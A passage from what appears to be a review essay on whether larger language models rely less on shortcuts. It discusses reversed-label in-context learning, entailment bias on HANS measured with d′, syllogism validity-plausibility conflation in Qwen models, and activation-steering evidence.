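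Later studies broadly agree. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks and found that none learned to use reversed labels correctly. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that reversed labels affected the larger ones more, whether or not they had been instruction-tuned.

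Shi and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation, based on very simple versions of the transformer, the architecture that language models use. A small model has room for only the most important features of the input, while a larger one also covers minor features. If the small model already covers everything that matters for a task, the extra features only add noise:

*Extra error of the larger model* ≈ (number of extra features ÷ number of examples) × (signal strength + label noise)

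Doubling the number of examples halves this extra error. But if some of the extra features matter, the larger model also gains from using them, and that gain can outweigh the extra error. The theory therefore predicts that a larger model can do better or worse, depending on which effect is larger.

To test this idea, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence from a mathematics dataset to film reviews. They then looked at the models' attention, which controls how much information passes between words in a transformer. Llama 2 13B attended mostly to the review, while the 70B model attended to both the review and the added sentence. However, high attention to the added sentence doesn't prove that it changed the answer.

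Following reversed labels isn't necessarily a mistake, because the examples consistently use them. The experiments show that some larger models adapt more to their prompts, which can help or harm. This may partly explain why MNLI examples pushed LLaMA-2-Chat 70B so strongly towards "entailment", although those examples rarely contain complete word overlap. It can't explain why LLaMA-3-Instruct 70B did worse than the 8B model on the constituent part of HANS, because that prompt had no examples.

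### Misreading a sentence or preferring an answer

A model may label "The senator near the lawyer danced" as entailing "The lawyer danced" because it misreads the first sentence, or because it parses the sentence correctly but is biased towards "entailment" when two sentences look alike. Fixing the misreading requires better language ability, but a different decision threshold may be enough to correct the bias. For example, adjusting the threshold raised MT-NLG's HANS score.

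Several tests could help to separate the two:

| Test | If the model prefers an answer | If the model misreads the sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare its probabilities of "entailment" | Entailed pairs tend to score higher | The two kinds of pair score about the same |
| Ask who danced | It usually names the senator | It often names the lawyer |
| Look for the correct answer in its internal activity | A simple classifier can find it | A simple classifier can't find it |
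| Move the threshold | Errors on one label fall more than errors on the other rise | Errors mostly move from one label to the other |

Probabilities are the simplest evidence, but many papers report only final answers. Those still allow a rough estimate with a method from signal detection theory. Suppose that a model gives each pair an entailment score, and that the scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs follow two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the curves is then:

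*d′* = z(share of entailed pairs accepted) − z(share of non-entailed pairs accepted)

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations. A general preference for "entailment" raises both shares but leaves *d′* unchanged. Mueller and colleagues' results on HANS give a *d′* of about 2.3 for PaLM and 2.4 for Flan-PaLM, although Flan-PaLM's balanced accuracy is ten points lower. This supports the idea that instruction tuning mainly moved the threshold. But Flan-PaLM wrongly rejected only one of the 300 entailed pairs, and two more such errors would lower its *d′* to about 2.0.

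A threshold can also depend on the content of an item. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models whether syllogisms were valid. Half the arguments had true conclusions, such as "Some dogs are canines", and half had false ones, such as "Some dogs are cats". Validity depends only on the form of an argument, so the truth of the conclusion should make no difference. These are the accuracies of two Qwen models, in per cent:

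| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning first | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, reasoning first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Valid, true | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| Valid, false | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| Invalid, true | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| Invalid, false | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

Without reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B separated valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether the conclusion was true or false, with balanced accuracy of 84% and 79% respectively. But it called far more arguments valid when the conclusion was true, as if it had a lower threshold for them. A general preference for "valid" would not produce this pattern, because it would affect arguments with true and false conclusions alike.

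When Qwen2.5-32B reasoned before answering, its overall accuracy rose from 82% to 95% and most of the bias disappeared. The model could evidently work out many of the answers it got wrong when answering directly. On HANS, by contrast, reasoning barely changed the average balanced accuracy of the models in Shortcut Suite. Those models were older, so the difference may come from the models as well as the task.

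Bertolazzi and colleagues also recorded each model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, just before each answer. They averaged these lists over the arguments that the model called valid, then subtracted the average for those it called invalid. The result is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to "valid". They found a direction for "true" in the same way, using judgements about single statements.

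Adding or subtracting the "valid" or "true" direction in the later layers of Qwen2.5-32B reversed nearly all its answers on the matching task. The two directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.64 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For two control concepts, the similarity to "valid" was between −0.17 and 0.13. Pushing a model towards "true" also made it more likely to call an argument valid. The bias was larger in models where the two directions were more alike. When the researchers adjusted the activity to separate the two concepts, the bias shrank and accuracy rose.

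The rise in accuracy suggests that the models had useful information about validity that their direct answers didn't fully reflect. The "valid" direction alone would not show this, because the researchers built it from the models' own answers, including the wrong ones. To test whether a model has the right answer but doesn't give it, researchers would need to train a classifier on the correct labels instead.

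All the items in a HANS subcase share a label and a sentence pattern, so such a classifier could learn the patterns even if the model didn't represent what they mean. Researchers would have to train it on some subcases and test it on others. They would also need to change the model's internal activity and see whether its answers change, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

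Existing HANS results point to both problems. LLaMA-2-Chat 70B may mostly have had too low a threshold for accepting conclusions, but a low threshold alone can't explain why LLaMA-3-Instruct 70B accepted more false conclusions than true ones on the constituent part.

### The case that scale helps

The additive rule also explains how scale can remove a shortcut. If larger models read more accurately without giving the shortcut more weight, their reading will eventually outweigh it. LLaMA-3-Instruct 70B had very little trouble with the lexical overlap part of HANS, so larger models can stop relying on even the shortcut that HANS is best known for testing.

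Larger models may also be harder to push towards a shortcut. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning widened the frequency gap by ten points for Llama 3 8B but by only two for the 70B model. Before fine-tuning, the 70B model's gap was no smaller, but its score on pairs that break the pattern was within four points of the 8B model's score on pairs that fit it. The larger model would therefore still be the better choice.

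The largest model in McKenna and colleagues' study, PaLM, was the least affected by familiar facts. On RTE, PaLM scored four points lower on pairs where the familiar-fact shortcut fails than on pairs where the shortcut works. The drop was 25 points for LLaMA and 37 for GPT-3.5. But the three models differ in much more than size, so this is weak evidence about scale.

Jerry Wei and colleagues found a clearer benefit from scale within one model family when the examples and test items came from different sources. They gave InstructGPT models film reviews from one dataset, with "foo" and "bar" as the labels, and tested them on reviews from another. The smallest model, text-ada-001, dropped from 80% to 54% or 44%, depending on which dataset supplied the examples. The two largest lost at most four points. The larger models had learned something about sentiment that carried over to other reviews,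 though this test included no shortcut that would have led to wrong answers.

Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) found in *Too Big to Fool* that larger models in the same family were better at resisting deliberately misleading information in a prompt. They were also better at following legitimate instructions, so they weren't simply ignoring the prompt. These findings can be consistent with the reversed-label results, because a larger model may be better at both learning an unusual task and spotting a false claim. Dozens of consistently reversed examples are good evidence that the task has changed, whereas a model can check a misleading statement against its own knowledge.

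Improvement between generations is harder to credit to size, since even the smallest Llama 3 model in Meta's tests showed no PAWS penalty.
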